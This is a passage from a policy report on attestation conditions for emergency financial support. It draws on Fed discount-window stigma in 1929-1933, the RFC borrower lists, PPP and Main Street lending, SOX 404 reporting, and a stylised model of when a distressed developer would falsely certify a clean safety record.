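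To connect these results to the discount window, Gorton and colleagues repeated the exercise for the recession of 1920 and 1921, when banks borrowed heavily from the Fed. The link almost vanished, with $\gamma$ for loans and wages at 0.034, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They take this as a sign that banks willing to use the window could keep lending to their customers. The comparison assumes that dependence scores from 1922 to 1928 also fit the earlier recession. A more serious problem is that the two periods differed in more than stigma, since the discount rate in 1920 was below market rates.

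For Gorton and colleagues' other test, the published version ranks the twelve Reserve districts by how much banks had borrowed from the Fed, relative to their assets, in each year from 1915 to 1928. The damage to industry after 1929 was concentrated in states in the districts with below-median borrowing. This fits the idea that banks in those districts had learned to avoid borrowing from the Fed, but low borrowing could also mean that they had less need or poorer collateral. Because the ranking ends in 1928, it cannot reflect any effect of the Board's letter of February 1929.

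Gorton and colleagues call the district test suggestive and write that it does not establish causation. They say it is hard to rule out a fall in demand that happened to hit credit-dependent industries hardest. They got similar results, though, when they used older features of each state's banking system, such as how common branch banking was in 1920, to isolate differences in the strength of its banks. Their industrial data come from a census taken every two years, so the figures run into late 1931, when a nationwide banking crisis had begun, but measuring the change in bank loans only up to 1930 made almost no difference. The effect was smaller when they gave all states equal weight, which suggests that it came mostly from the large ones.

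Evidence from interest rates also favours their account. The gap between the rates banks charged and the yield on short-term Treasury securities widened more in 1930 than in the other years they examined. If customers had stopped wanting loans, banks would have had little reason to charge relatively more for them. But the wider gap could also reflect fear of default.

### Other reasons to stay away

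The Fed had been discouraging banks from borrowing for years before the letter. According to Gorton and Metrick, it changed its policy in the early 1920s after officials noticed how many banks had come to rely on the discount window. In August 1925, 588 member banks had been in debt to the Fed for at least a year, and 239 of these had been borrowing since 1920. The Fed guessed in an internal review that at least four-fifths of the national banks that had failed since 1920 had been habitual borrowers. In its annual report for 1926, it stated that continuous borrowing as a general practice was inconsistent with the purpose of the Federal Reserve Act. A banker who knew this could easily conclude that borrowing looked like a symptom of failure. In the 1929 letter, the Fed added a new reason for disapproving of borrowing, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the older one.

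The price of borrowing is another possible explanation, though the sources differ in emphasis. Gorton and colleagues stress that borrowing was cheap in 1920 and 1921. *Why Was There No Banking Panic in 1920-1921?* stresses that the Fed had just raised its discount rates sharply, and that the Reserve Banks in the hardest-hit districts still expanded credit to their members early in the recession. Both could be right, since a rate can rise sharply and still be below the market rate. If banks borrowed then because it was cheap, they may have stayed away in 1930 partly because it no longer was. If they borrowed because the Reserve Banks were willing to lend, the Reserve Banks' attitude towards borrowers matters more.

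The cost of borrowing does not explain well why banks avoided Fed loans in the spring of 1929. Fisher noted that even a 6 percent discount rate would only have brought the Fed close to general market rates, so at 5 percent the banks that were afraid to borrow were passing up cheap money. For the Depression, Bordo and Wheelock cite Wheelock's 1990 estimate, which found that demand for discount loans fell even after allowing for economic activity, the reserves banks already had, and the gap between the discount rate and a market rate. They interpret this as a sign that banks had become less willing or less able to borrow.

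Some banks could not borrow because they had run out of collateral that the Fed could accept. Together, banks held far more eligible paper than they ever borrowed against, but it was unevenly spread, and a bank with only mortgages and long-term loans had nothing acceptable to pledge. Congress partly fixed this in February 1932 by allowing Reserve Banks, in exceptional circumstances, to lend to smaller member banks against any satisfactory asset, with the approval of at least five Board members and at a rate at least one percentage point higher than usual. Before then, a bank without eligible paper could look the same as one that was too proud or frightened to apply. Lack of collateral is a weaker explanation for the banking system as a whole, since banks were buying more of the Treasury securities that the Fed would lend against.

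Banks also had reason to fear their depositors. Bordo and Wheelock quote Friedman and Schwartz's view that banks' aversion to borrowing grew stronger once depositors were studying balance sheets to guess which bank would fail next. This fear was separate from the fear of annoying a Reserve Bank, and reassurance from the Fed would not have removed it. Yet deposits barely fell at first. Gorton and Metrick argue that depositors had not noticed the Fed's change of policy and assumed that banks would borrow if they had to. On their account, the runs came only after large banks had visibly failed, so banks had been worrying about a reaction that had not yet happened.

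Finally, most American banks could not normally borrow from the Fed. *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017) reports that only 7,246 of the 18,734 banks operating in June 1932 were members of the system. Most of the banks that failed in late 1930 and early 1931 were small non-members. The Fed did not normally offer these banks discount window loans, so they had not turned one down.

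### The publication of borrowers' names

The clearest evidence about banks' fear of being seen to borrow comes from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC). Congress created it in January 1932 to lend to banks and other companies, including banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The RFC charged interest rates 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the Fed's, demanded a bank's best assets as security, and could lend as little as a fifth of what those assets were worth. But it kept its borrowers' names secret and used elaborate codes to communicate with them.

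A law of 21 July 1932 required the RFC to send Congress a monthly list of new borrowers. President Hoover had considered a veto, but the Senate majority leader assured him that the names would stay private unless Congress decided otherwise. On 22 August the clerk of the House, South Trimble, released the first list anyway, and the *New York Times* published it. Trimble released four more lists by late January 1933. Together the lists named every bank whose loan the RFC had authorised between 21 July and the end of 1932, along with earlier borrowers of more than $100,000. Smaller loans from before 21 July stayed secret, as did all discount window loans.

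Gorton and Metrick report that the RFC had lent about $1 billion before the disclosures, roughly half of it to banks. Afterwards, net lending to banks levelled off, and four years later it was below $500 million, while lending to other borrowers had risen above $2 billion. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that publicity kept banks from borrowing. Net lending also falls when banks repay, and deposit insurance, introduced in 1933, reduced the danger of runs.

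Anbil and Vossmeyer studied 410 member banks in the Atlanta Reserve district, which could choose between the two lenders. After the first list appeared, some banks kept borrowing from the RFC, some switched away from it, and others avoided it completely. Those that stayed were the weakest. Compared with the banks that avoided the RFC, their holdings of safe assets fell by 8.5 percentage points and their lending by 5.8 points.

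In this district, 98 banks borrowed from the RFC after learning that newspapers could publish their names, which counts against the idea that desperate banks would rather fail than ask for help. The banks that left the RFC were those with alternatives. Another 105 banks borrowed from the discount window in the same period, so three years after direct pressure, the Fed could be a more discreet and attractive lender than the RFC. Nationally, 44 percent of banks had received RFC loans by the middle of 1933.

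Banks did not have to confess to anything for the lists to be damaging. Their names were enough.

### The Mississippi comparison

The letter of February 1929 went to all the Reserve Banks, but they later treated struggling banks differently. The boundary between the Atlanta and St. Louis districts ran through Mississippi. In a 2009 study summarised by Bordo and Wheelock, the economists Gary Richardson and William Troost used this boundary as a natural experiment, comparing how banks on each side fared in a panic in 1930. The Atlanta Reserve Bank rushed cash to the affected area, made emergency loans to member banks, and helped them lend to non-members. The St. Louis Reserve Bank was less active. Fewer banks failed on Atlanta's side, and commercial lending and economic activity held up better there.

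The Atlanta Fed had done something similar in Florida in 1929. It shipped in large amounts of currency to reassure depositors and got the Board's permission to lend to banks outside the Federal Reserve System. Bordo and Wheelock cite research concluding that this stopped the panic.

The comparison is good evidence that emergency lending saved banks, but weaker evidence about why banks on the St. Louis side borrowed less. Those banks may have been reluctant to ask, but the St. Louis Fed may also have been reluctant to lend. Gorton and Metrick wonder how Atlanta overcame or avoided the stigma that depressed borrowing elsewhere. A lender that brings cash before any bank applies may spare banks much of the embarrassment of borrowing. The same national warning applied to banks in both halves of the state, so it alone cannot explain why they fared differently.

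### Whether any bank preferred to fail

The popular account is true only if some bank could have borrowed but failed because it refused to affirm that it had made no speculative loans, and none of these histories names such a bank.

The best-known failure of 1930 was the Bank of United States, a mid-sized New York City bank and Federal Reserve member that closed on 11 December. There is no sign that it objected to making a statement about its loans. According to Bordo and Wheelock, the New York Reserve Bank had taken part in talks about rescuing it through a merger, but the talks collapsed when neither the Reserve Bank nor the city's other large banks would guarantee $20 million of its assets. Caldwell and Company, the Tennessee firm whose collapse in November 1930 set off runs across the South, is no better as an example. Gorton and Metrick mention that it controlled a large chain of banks,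 but not that it refused an affirmation.

Some member banks may well have failed because they borrowed too little or too late. Gorton and Metrick come close to saying this when they write that banks had repeatedly heard they should not use the discount window, feared the stigma, and did not use it. Failure caused by such avoidance would be serious, but it differs from choosing to fail rather than sign an attestation. More commonly, banks seem to have cut lending to survive.

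There is reasonably good evidence that banks avoided borrowing. The New York Fed reported it in June 1929, Wheelock's estimate suggests it also happened during the Depression, and the RFC disclosures show that some banks left the RFC once it could no longer protect their privacy. It is not known how much of this avoidance the 1929 letter caused. The 1920s policy, poor collateral and frightened depositors would have reduced borrowing somewhat even without the letter.

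Evidence of concealment is much thinner. Banks reported the customers' loans that increased in the spring of 1929, which is how Hamlin could add them up. The increase is closer to reclassification, or to speculators finding another lender, than to banks hiding speculation. The secrecy around RFC loans hid that a bank had borrowed, and the RFC fully agreed to it. It did not hide misconduct from the RFC.

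Banks could have lied in writing only on the routine eligibility certificate. The staff summary in Hamlin's scrapbook shows that a bank also had to state whether it had the customer's financial statement on file, so a suspicious Reserve Bank could ask to see it. The summary contains no count of false certificates. Since the Fed did not ask banks to attest to their speculative lending as a whole, nobody can know how many would have signed falsely to get a loan.

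## When a distressed firm discloses, lies or does not apply

The small model below illustrates when a firm would gain from signing a false attestation. It is original to this report, not a published result, and its round figures are not based on data. Economists have studied most of its components separately, which helps in judging how far to trust it.

### The basic decision

The developer in the opening case has an unreported break-in and six weeks of cash. If it gets support and survives, it is worth $S$ to its owners. If it fails, it is worth nothing. Disclosing the break-in costs $D$ in fines and lost customers, and a developer that discloses gets support with probability $q$. A developer that signs a false attestation gets support for certain, but with probability $p$ somebody later detects the lie and the owners lose everything. On average, its choices are worth:

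- $q(S - D)$ if it discloses
- $(1 - p)S$ if it lies
- 0 if it does not apply

The cost of disclosure counts only when the developer survives, because a failed company has nothing left to pay it with. Honesty therefore pays when

$$p \ge 1 - q\left(1 - \frac{D}{S}\right)$$

Suppose $S$ is 100 and $D$ is 20. If disclosure never blocks support, an honest developer gets 80 for certain, and lying is worth no more than that once the detection rate reaches 20%. If disclosure blocks support half the time, honesty is worth only 40 on average, and the detection rate has to reach 60%. Under a clean-record condition, a developer that admits the break-in gets nothing, so the detection rate has to reach 100% because any chance of getting away with the lie is better than certain failure.

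A developer that is about to fail and cares only about its owners' money never does better by not applying than by lying, so it would sign almost any attestation. In the popular account of 1929, by contrast, banks chose to fail. That account makes sense only if the bankers cared about something besides the owners' money, such as avoiding prison or keeping a clear conscience.

The case where disclosure never blocks support matches a standard result in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) about when people who have done something harmful will report themselves. Someone who reports pays a fixed penalty $r$. Someone who doesn't report is inspected with probability $p$ and, if inspected, pays a larger penalty $s$. People report when $r$ is no more than $ps$. If $r$ is 20 and $s$ is 100, inspectors have to examine at least 20% of those who don't report.

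Refusing support to developers that disclose effectively raises the penalty for honesty. In the example, the effective penalty rises from 20 to 60 if disclosure blocks support half the time, and to 100, the same as for a detected lie, if support requires a clean record. In the best scheme Kaplow and Shavell could design, liars face the maximum penalty and people who tell the truth pay only the fixed amount.

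They also considered harmful acts of different severity, which bears on reclassification. Suppose a developer pays 20 for admitting a serious incident, 10 for a minor one and nothing for reporting a clean record, and a detected liar loses 100 in total. Under their formula, the authority inspects 20% of the developers that report a clean record, about 11% of those that report a minor incident, and none of those that admit a serious one. Inspecting the most serious confessions would be a waste, because nobody gains by confessing to something worse than the truth. But a developer that reclassifies a serious break-in as minor saves 10, so the authority has to check some of the minor reports.

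Kaplow and Shavell focus mainly on saving the cost of inspections. They mention only in a footnote that an early report can also limit the damage, as with a toxic spill. For the company whose servers are still open, limiting the damage could easily be the largest benefit of an honest report.

### Fines and prison

A larger fine deters lying better, up to a point. Suppose disclosure never blocks support and a detected liar pays a fine instead of losing everything. With a fine of 50, the detection rate has to reach 40% before the owners do better by being honest. A fine of 100 cuts this to 20%. A fine of 1,000 leaves it at 20%, because the owners have only 100 to lose.

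Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this limit for accidents. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it could never pay more than it owns. A developer with six weeks of cash is an extreme case, since it has almost nothing to lose unless the lie succeeds. If the agency detects the lie before paying out and only refuses the application, the developer is no worse off than if it had never applied.

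Shavell also compared two liability rules, and his results favor guaranteeing support to developers that disclose. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, and taking care only makes accidents less likely. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing, so firms start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth. Guaranteed support would give developers a similarly strong incentive to disclose, whereas disclosure would only improve their chances if the agency decided case by case.

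One remedy Shavell discusses is to make other parties who have money liable for what the firm does, which works to the extent that they can control the firm. A large investor in the developer could be such a party. Another remedy is criminal punishment, especially prison, which can deter people who have no money to lose.

To add prison to the model, suppose that the chief executive values the company's survival at 100, as the owners do, and regards prison as an additional loss of 300. The required detection rates are then a quarter of what they were:

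| How disclosure affects support | Only the company is at risk | The signer also risks prison |
|---|---|---|
| Never blocks it | 20% | 5% |
| Blocks it half the time | 60% | 15% |
| Always blocks it (clean-record condition) | 100% | 25% |

A personal fine would help less than prison, because an officer can't pay more than they own. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, studies firms in which both the principal and the agent hired to prevent accidents may be unable to pay. Society has to pay for prison, but Kaplow and Shavell point out that in their scheme the threat costs nothing, because everybody who has done harm reports it and nobody goes to prison. This depends on the guilty having a tolerable way to confess.

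Under a clean-record condition, a chief executive who fears prison and faces a detection rate above 25% will not sign a false attestation, but cannot get support by telling the truth either. The developer fails without applying, and the break-in may still be unreported. Under a disclosure condition, the same threat of personal liability would lead the chief executive to file the overdue report and sign.

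The owners may also look for someone else to sign. A new chief financial officer who has never seen the memo could sign in good faith, and threatening an honest officer with prison would not reveal the break-in.

### A firm that can survive alone

A healthier developer with the same kind of unreported break-in is worth 70 without support and 100 with it. If a false attestation is detected, its owners lose the 70 as well. When support requires a clean record, the developer is worth 70 if it doesn't apply and an expected $100(1 - p)$ if it lies, where $p$ is the detection rate, so it lies only if that rate is below 30%. The distressed developer would lie at almost any detection rate.

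Under a disclosure condition, the agency might also turn down the healthier developer after it discloses. The developer would survive, but it would be worth only 50 after the cost of disclosure. If the agency turns down half of the developers that disclose, disclosing is worth 65 on average, compared with 70 for staying away. The healthier developer would prefer to disclose only if the agency supported more than two-thirds of those that did.

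The next table shows what each developer does at three detection rates, leaving out prison and stigma.

| Developer and condition | 10% detection | 25% detection | 65% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, clean record required | Lies | Lies | Lies |
| Distressed, disclosure blocks support half the time | Lies | Lies | Discloses |
| Distressed, disclosure never blocks support | Lies | Discloses | Discloses |
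| Healthier, clean record required | Lies | Lies | Stays away |
| Healthier, disclosure blocks support half the time | Lies | Lies | Stays away |
| Healthier, disclosure never blocks support | Lies | Discloses | Discloses |

At a detection rate of 65%, a clean-record condition drives away the healthier developer and leaves the distressed one, which lies.

Now suppose the healthier developer has had no incident. It can sign truthfully, but it will still decline support if the harm from stigma exceeds the 30 it stands to gain. Requiring an attestation can make it more reluctant. Suppose the harm from stigma is 20, leaving a net gain of 10, and a prosecutor might wrongly decide that a trivial event was a serious incident. The owners would still apply if they thought the chance of this was below 12.5%. A chief executive who also risked prison would want it below about 2.6%.

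Kaplow and Shavell noticed that if a scheme works so well that all the guilty confess, the only people it punishes for false reports, through such mistakes, are innocent.

### Where the stigma comes from

So far stigma has been an arbitrary number. *Over-the-counter loans, adverse selection, and stigma in the interbank market* (Ennis and Weinberg, 2012) models how stigma could arise from rational guesses about who borrows. A bank in the model needs cash now and owns a long-term asset that is either good or worthless. It looks for another bank to borrow from, and any bank it finds can inspect the asset. It can also borrow from the central bank, which charges every bank the same rate. Later the bank has to sell its asset to outside investors, who cannot always tell whether the asset is good but may see that the bank borrowed from the central bank.

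Under some conditions, banks with good assets borrow from the central bank only if they can't find a private lender. Banks with worthless assets go to the central bank even when they have found a private lender. If 90% of banks have good assets and 80% find a private lender, only about 64% of the central bank's borrowers have good assets. Investors who know this pay less for an asset if they have seen its owner borrow from the central bank. To avoid that discount, a bank with good assets may be willing to pay a private lender more than the central bank charges.

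Stigma in this model depends on who borrows and on outsiders finding out. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2015) describes how, before the Fed existed, private clearing houses kept each member's emergency borrowing secret during a panic and stopped publishing figures for individual banks. Loan terms seem to matter less than one might expect. *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies* (Hu and Zhang, 2018) notes that in 2008 to 2010 banks avoided the discount window but readily used a special Fed auction with the same borrowing requirements. In Ennis and Weinberg's model, lowering the central bank's rate can even widen the gap between that rate and what good banks pay to avoid borrowing from the central bank.

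A safety attestation could reduce or increase the stigma of emergency support. If outsiders believed the attestations, receiving support would suggest that a developer had a good safety record. If they followed the reasoning in the table and expected distressed developers to lie, they would distrust any developer that received support, and safe developers would have even more reason not to apply.

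Ennis and Weinberg focused on cases where good banks with no private lender borrow from the central bank despite the stigma. The distressed developer is in the same position. This fits Scott's (2026) objection in *Stigma and the Discount Window* that nobody has shown that stigma deters banks from borrowing when they need money to avoid failure. Silicon Valley Bank tried to borrow from the discount window before it collapsed in March 2023, but according to Scott, operational problems and collateral policies prevented it. Discount window lending rose from $4.6 billion to $152 billion within a week as other banks came under stress. Banks can't have been very worried about stigma that week, although some may have waited too long to borrow.

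### Choosing not to know

Many attestations contain the words "to our knowledge". This protects honest officers, since nobody can vouch for every server in a large company, but it also rewards officers who avoid looking for problems. In the opening case, the engineers suspect that the same password opened servers at two more companies. Suppose there is an even chance that the logs would reveal another break-in besides the one they know about.

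If nobody checks the logs, the chief executive can sign truthfully and the company is worth 100. A check finds nothing half the time, which leaves the value at 100. The other half of the time the company has to disclose, and is worth 80 even if disclosure never blocks support. Checking therefore costs the company 10 on average, before paying anybody to check. Under a clean-record condition, checking costs 50 on average if the company then tells the truth, or 12.5 if it lies and faces a 25% chance of being caught. The disclosure condition is better, but it still gives the company a reason not to check.

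Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a similar problem with consumer products. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If the law requires the firm to disclose what it learns, the information is worth less to it because it can't withhold bad news, so it investigates less. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have but leads them to gather less of it, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

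A developer seeking emergency support has even less reason to investigate than these firms do. In the product model, a firm may discover that its product is safer than customers assumed and charge more for it, so investigating has some value even when disclosure is mandatory. The developer gets the same guarantee whether it searches its logs and finds nothing or never searches them, so searching can't improve its position and may worsen it.

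Society is not always worse off for lacking a piece of information. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that only gives someone foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of something. Knowing which servers the password opened is clearly useful, because their owners could change the password.

Deliberate ignorance has been a practical problem in environmental law. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how Coors Brewing Company discovered, during a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed its findings, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would not otherwise have known about.

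They argue that ordinary fines cannot make firms both look for problems and fix them, because an investigation leaves evidence that helps the regulator. Suppose a firm is causing 100 of environmental harm, and finding the cause would cost it 10 and fixing it 60. The regulator catches an unfixed problem half the time if the firm has investigated, but only a fifth of the time if it has not. With a fine of 200, a firm that has investigated expects to pay 100 if it leaves the problem unfixed, which equals the harm, so it fixes the problem. But a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only 40, less than the 70 it would cost to find and fix the problem, so it doesn't look, and society misses out on a net gain of 30.

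Pfaff and Sanchirico would charge higher fines to firms that did not investigate. In this example, a fine of 500 would be enough, since a fifth of 500 is 100. But a regulator often can't tell how hard a firm looked, so they also suggest judging by what it can see, such as whether the firm disclosed or corrected the violation. They assume that firms can pay whatever fine the regulator needs to set, but a developer that is nearly out of cash can't. A more credible threat would be to withhold the guarantee until the regulator has checked the logs.

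Protecting firms that investigate themselves can do harm if the protection is too broad. Guerrero and Innes compared US states from 1989 to 2003 and found that limited protection for self-audits tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

Ignorance also may not protect a firm, because US courts can treat someone who strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as having known it. A lawyer's message telling engineers not to check the logs until the loan closes would be good evidence of deliberate avoidance, which is harder to prove against a company that never kept logs.

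### Why silence does not settle the matter

The agency might not need to require an attestation, because safe developers would want to prove that they are safe. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have mentioned them. If the seller promises at least six, buyers assume exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number. By this reasoning, the agency could assume the worst about any developer that kept quiet, and all but the worst would then volunteer their records.

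In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal information about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", to which the salesman's best response is full disclosure.

Both results depend on conditions that a safety attestation does not meet. Grossman considered statements that anybody can check afterwards at no cost, such as a count of apples. An agency can't count incidents that appear only in a developer's internal memos. Buyers also need to know that the seller is holding something back, which *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* treats as a key assumption of the theory. Polinsky and Shavell show that when customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or never looked, they mark down its product only partly, and some firms keep their bad news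 secret. If 10 developers in a hundred are hiding an incident and another 60 have never investigated, only one silent developer in seven is hiding anything.

A developer's decision not to apply is even harder to interpret, because it may not need the money. The reasoning about apples works much better once everybody knows the developer is running out of cash. If it then turns down a guarantee rather than sign the attestation, its customers and remaining investors will probably guess why. That prospect gives it another reason to sign, even if the attestation is false.

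### Hiding incidents before trouble starts

A clean-record condition that developers know about in advance can affect them long before they need support. Suppose a developer that is doing well has an incident, and thinks there is a 20% chance it will need support within the period the attestation covers. It would lose 5 by reporting promptly and an average of 10 in ordinary penalties by hiding the incident, so without the condition it would report.

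A clean-record condition reverses this. Once the developer has reported the incident, it can never sign, even falsely, because the report is on file. If it hides the incident, it keeps the option of lying later. At a 25% detection rate, that option would be worth 75 in a crisis, or 15 today given the 20% chance of a crisis. That is more than the extra 5 that hiding costs in ordinary penalties, so the developer hides the incident even though, four times out of five, it never asks for support.

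A disclosure condition does not have this effect as long as a reported incident never blocks support, and it slightly strengthens the case for reporting early. A developer that reports promptly can sign later with no further loss, while one that hid its incident would still lose 20 by disclosing it.

Some developers would conceal incidents under any rule, and the condition should not be blamed for that. Suppose there are 100 distressed developers, each with one serious incident, and 60 have reported theirs while 40 have not. The agency then introduces a clean-record condition without warning. The 60 cannot sign, and they fail. The other 40 sign falsely. At a detection rate of 25%, about 10 of them are later caught and also fail, while about 30 survive. The 40 were already hiding their incidents, so a count of false attestations would overstate the concealment that the condition caused. It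 did cause the 40 false statements and about 70 failures, 60 of them among developers that had obeyed the law.

If support required disclosure but was never refused because of what a developer disclosed, all 100 developers would survive and 40 hidden incidents would come to light. Measuring the effect of a real condition would require comparing reporting with and without it among otherwise similar developers. The same comparison is the right way to judge other industries' experience with certification.

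### Assumptions that drive the result

The result for clean-record conditions depends mainly on the assumption that a detected lie is no worse for the decision-maker than the company's failure. The prospect of prison can make it worse. The model also leaves out conscience. Some chief executives would let the company fail before signing a false statement, so the model probably predicts too much lying.

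Attitudes to risk make less difference. If disclosure never blocks support, honesty guarantees 80, which appeals to cautious owners. If their satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common textbook model of caution, the required detection rate falls from 20% to about 11%. When disclosure blocks support half the time, the rate falls only from 60% to 55%. Under a clean-record condition it stays at 100%, because honesty offers no guaranteed gain.

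The cost of disclosure matters much more. If reporting the break-in led to lawsuits that cost 60 instead of 20, the required detection rate would be 60% even if the agency supported every developer that disclosed. Even if an agency promises not to hold an incident against an applicant, customers and courts may still do so.

The model also assumes that the agency destroys any developer it catches lying. An agency that has guaranteed a loan may be reluctant to do this, because the public would have to repay the lender if the developer collapsed. If the agency spared half of the liars it caught, the required rate would double from 20% to 40%. Developers that expected leniency would lie more often, even if the official penalty were harsh.

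Finally, a developer responds to its own chance of being caught, rather than the average detection rate. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some people stay silent because they know they are unlikely to be caught. The risk of exposure is much smaller if three loyal engineers have read a memo about the break-in than if 30 have, some of whom the developer is about to lay off to save cash. The model treats the developer as one person, but any of those engineers could report the break-in without asking the chief executive.

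## What happened when other firms had to certify

In April 2020 the US government began lending to small businesses that the pandemic had shut down, relying mostly on what the businesses said about themselves. This program, the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), is probably the closest thing to a large trial of attestations for emergency support. It is better evidence about which firms will sign an attestation than about which will lie in one. Company accounts, defence contracts and a data breach at Uber are more useful evidence about lying, although none of them involved a rescue.

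### The Paycheck Protection Program

Banks made the PPP loans and the Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed them. If a borrower spent the money mainly on wages, the government forgave the loan, so for many firms it was closer to a grant. Applicants for ordinary SBA loans must be unable to get credit elsewhere. Congress dropped that test for PPP loans, as the law firm Hunton noted, and instead required firms to certify that economic uncertainty made the loan "necessary" to support their ongoing operations. According to another law firm, Akin Gump, the SBA copied this wording into its rules and application form without explaining the standard.

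"Necessary" turned out to be as vague as "serious" would be in a safety attestation. A restaurant chain with closed dining rooms and $50 million in the bank might survive on its savings for six months and fail in the ninth, so its finance chief could honestly have said that a loan was necessary or that it wasn't. The banks did not have to decide because they could rely on the borrower's certification, as Clark Hill's *New PPP Loan Guidance on Certification of Need* explains.

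The press then reported that large listed companies had taken loans. On 23 April, well after banks had paid out the first round of loans, the SBA and the Treasury issued new guidance that in effect changed the meaning of a statement companies had already signed. Venable (2020) pointed out that officials were telling borrowers for the first time to consider whether they could get money elsewhere. The agencies added that a public company with substantial market value and access to capital markets was unlikely to be able to certify in good faith (passage reproduced in National Law Review).

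They also said that a borrower that repaid the whole loan by 7 May would count as having certified in good faith. The SBA moved this date to 14 May and then to 18 May, as Pillsbury recounts. The day before the 14 May deadline, it announced that the same would apply to any borrower whose corporate group had received less than $2 million, so for these borrowers the certification of need more or less stopped mattering. For larger loans, the SBA planned to ask for the money back if it decided that a borrower had lacked an adequate basis for certifying, and to take no further action over the certification if the borrower repaid. It later sent questionnaires about need to borrowers of $2 million or more.

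Some large firms gave the money back. The owner of Ruth's Chris Steak House returned $20 million on the day the guidance came out. The burger chain Shake Shack had returned $10 million a few days earlier, so the guidance cannot have been its reason. Bad publicity is more likely, and Shake Shack had just raised money by selling shares. In 1932, too, the banks that stopped borrowing from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation after newspapers printed their names were the ones with other sources of funds.

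These firms had already taken the money, so we can learn little from them about firms that never applied. Clark Hill mentions that many businesses and nonprofits had struggled to decide whether they could certify. Some presumably did not apply, but the SBA had no way to count them.

False applications were common, though most of the known ones misstated something other than need. In 2023 the SBA's inspector general estimated that about $64 billion of PPP loans, roughly 8% of the money, had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers. The SBA itself thought the true amount was much lower. The inspector general had looked for signs such as suspicious internet addresses, bank accounts and employer identification numbers, which are good for catching invented companies and inflated payrolls but not a real, financially healthy company that had certified a need it did not have. Because the word "necessary"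 is so vague, it is hard to see how any check would catch such a company.

The repayment window is probably the most useful part of this episode for designing a safety attestation. It gave firms that had second thoughts about their certifications an easy way to correct them. The opening case has no such window, so a chief executive who signs a false statement in March and regrets it in April can correct it only by confessing to a possible crime.

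### The Main Street Lending Program

The Federal Reserve's Main Street programme was for companies that were often too large for the PPP and too small to benefit directly from the Federal Reserve's support for corporate bonds. The Federal Reserve (2021) recalled that credit was extremely tight when it circulated the first draft terms, and that firms were rapidly drawing down their existing credit lines. The programme could have lent $600 billion but lent only $17.5 billion, or 3% of that (Los Angeles Times, *Fed's aid program for midsize businesses spent only 3% of its total*, 2021). The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 1,830 borrowers.

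Some evidence suggests that certifications contributed to what looks at first like avoidance on a huge scale. ABA Banking Journal reported a survey of banks from the autumn of 2020, when the programme had lent just $1.9 billion. The two most common reasons banks gave for turning down applications were that some applicants had failed the programme's test based on EBITDA, a rough measure of earnings, and that the covenants and certifications were too restrictive for borrowers.

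Many of these restrictions were promises about future conduct. Yung's early article on the draft terms, *Take-Up on Fed's 'Main Street' May Fall Short*, listed limits on pay and share buybacks among the burdens on borrowers. An owner who dislikes a cap on executive pay has a reason to avoid the programme even if every statement they must make about the company's past would be true. The banks' survey answers lumped these promises together with statements about the past, so they don't show the effect of each.

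The price was another deterrent. Under the draft terms, borrowers would have paid 2.5 to 4 percentage points above a benchmark rate, which former Fed officials told Yung was high for small business loans. The minimum loan of $1 million would also have excluded many small firms. According to American Banker's *Fed's aid program for midsize businesses spent only 3% of its total*, banks felt underpaid for taking on the riskiest borrowers, and often gave healthier companies ordinary loans so they could keep all the profit. In the survey, almost all the banks that had not registered said they could meet eligible borrowers' needs without the programme.

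The programme also opened to borrowers late, in July, after much of the spring's demand for credit had reversed. Low take-up did not necessarily mean that it had failed. Minoiu, Zarutskie and Zlate found in *Motivating Banks to Lend?* (2021) that participating banks became more willing to lend outside the programme, perhaps because they knew that the Fed would buy most of a loan if conditions got worse.

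Before Main Street made its first loan, the Fed removed two certifications from the terms, one about financial need and one about keeping employees. Public Citizen thought that these and other revisions, which followed lobbying by the fossil fuel industry, had probably made the programme's failures worse. Removing the certifications did not attract many borrowers. The PPP kept its certification of need and lent about $800 billion, more than 40 times as much as Main Street. The two programmes served different firms, but the gap was most likely this large because PPP borrowers could have their loans forgiven, while Main Street borrowers had to repay theirs with interest.

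### Internal-control reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

There is normally no way to tell how many firms sign a false attestation, because nobody knows which of them had something to admit. Accounting researchers found a partial way around this. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals, requires listed companies to attest every year to the effectiveness of their internal controls. These are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also attest. The most serious kind of problem with these controls is called a material weakness.

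Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors caused by weak controls. All of them had a weakness when they attested, but only 32.4% reported one at the time, and that share fell over the years. The rest reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors also missed or passed over the problem.

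Some of the others had not found the weakness, either because it was well hidden or because nobody had looked very hard, so not all of them were lying. Rice and Weber separately analyzed what affects detection and what affects disclosure, and concluded that incentives influenced both.

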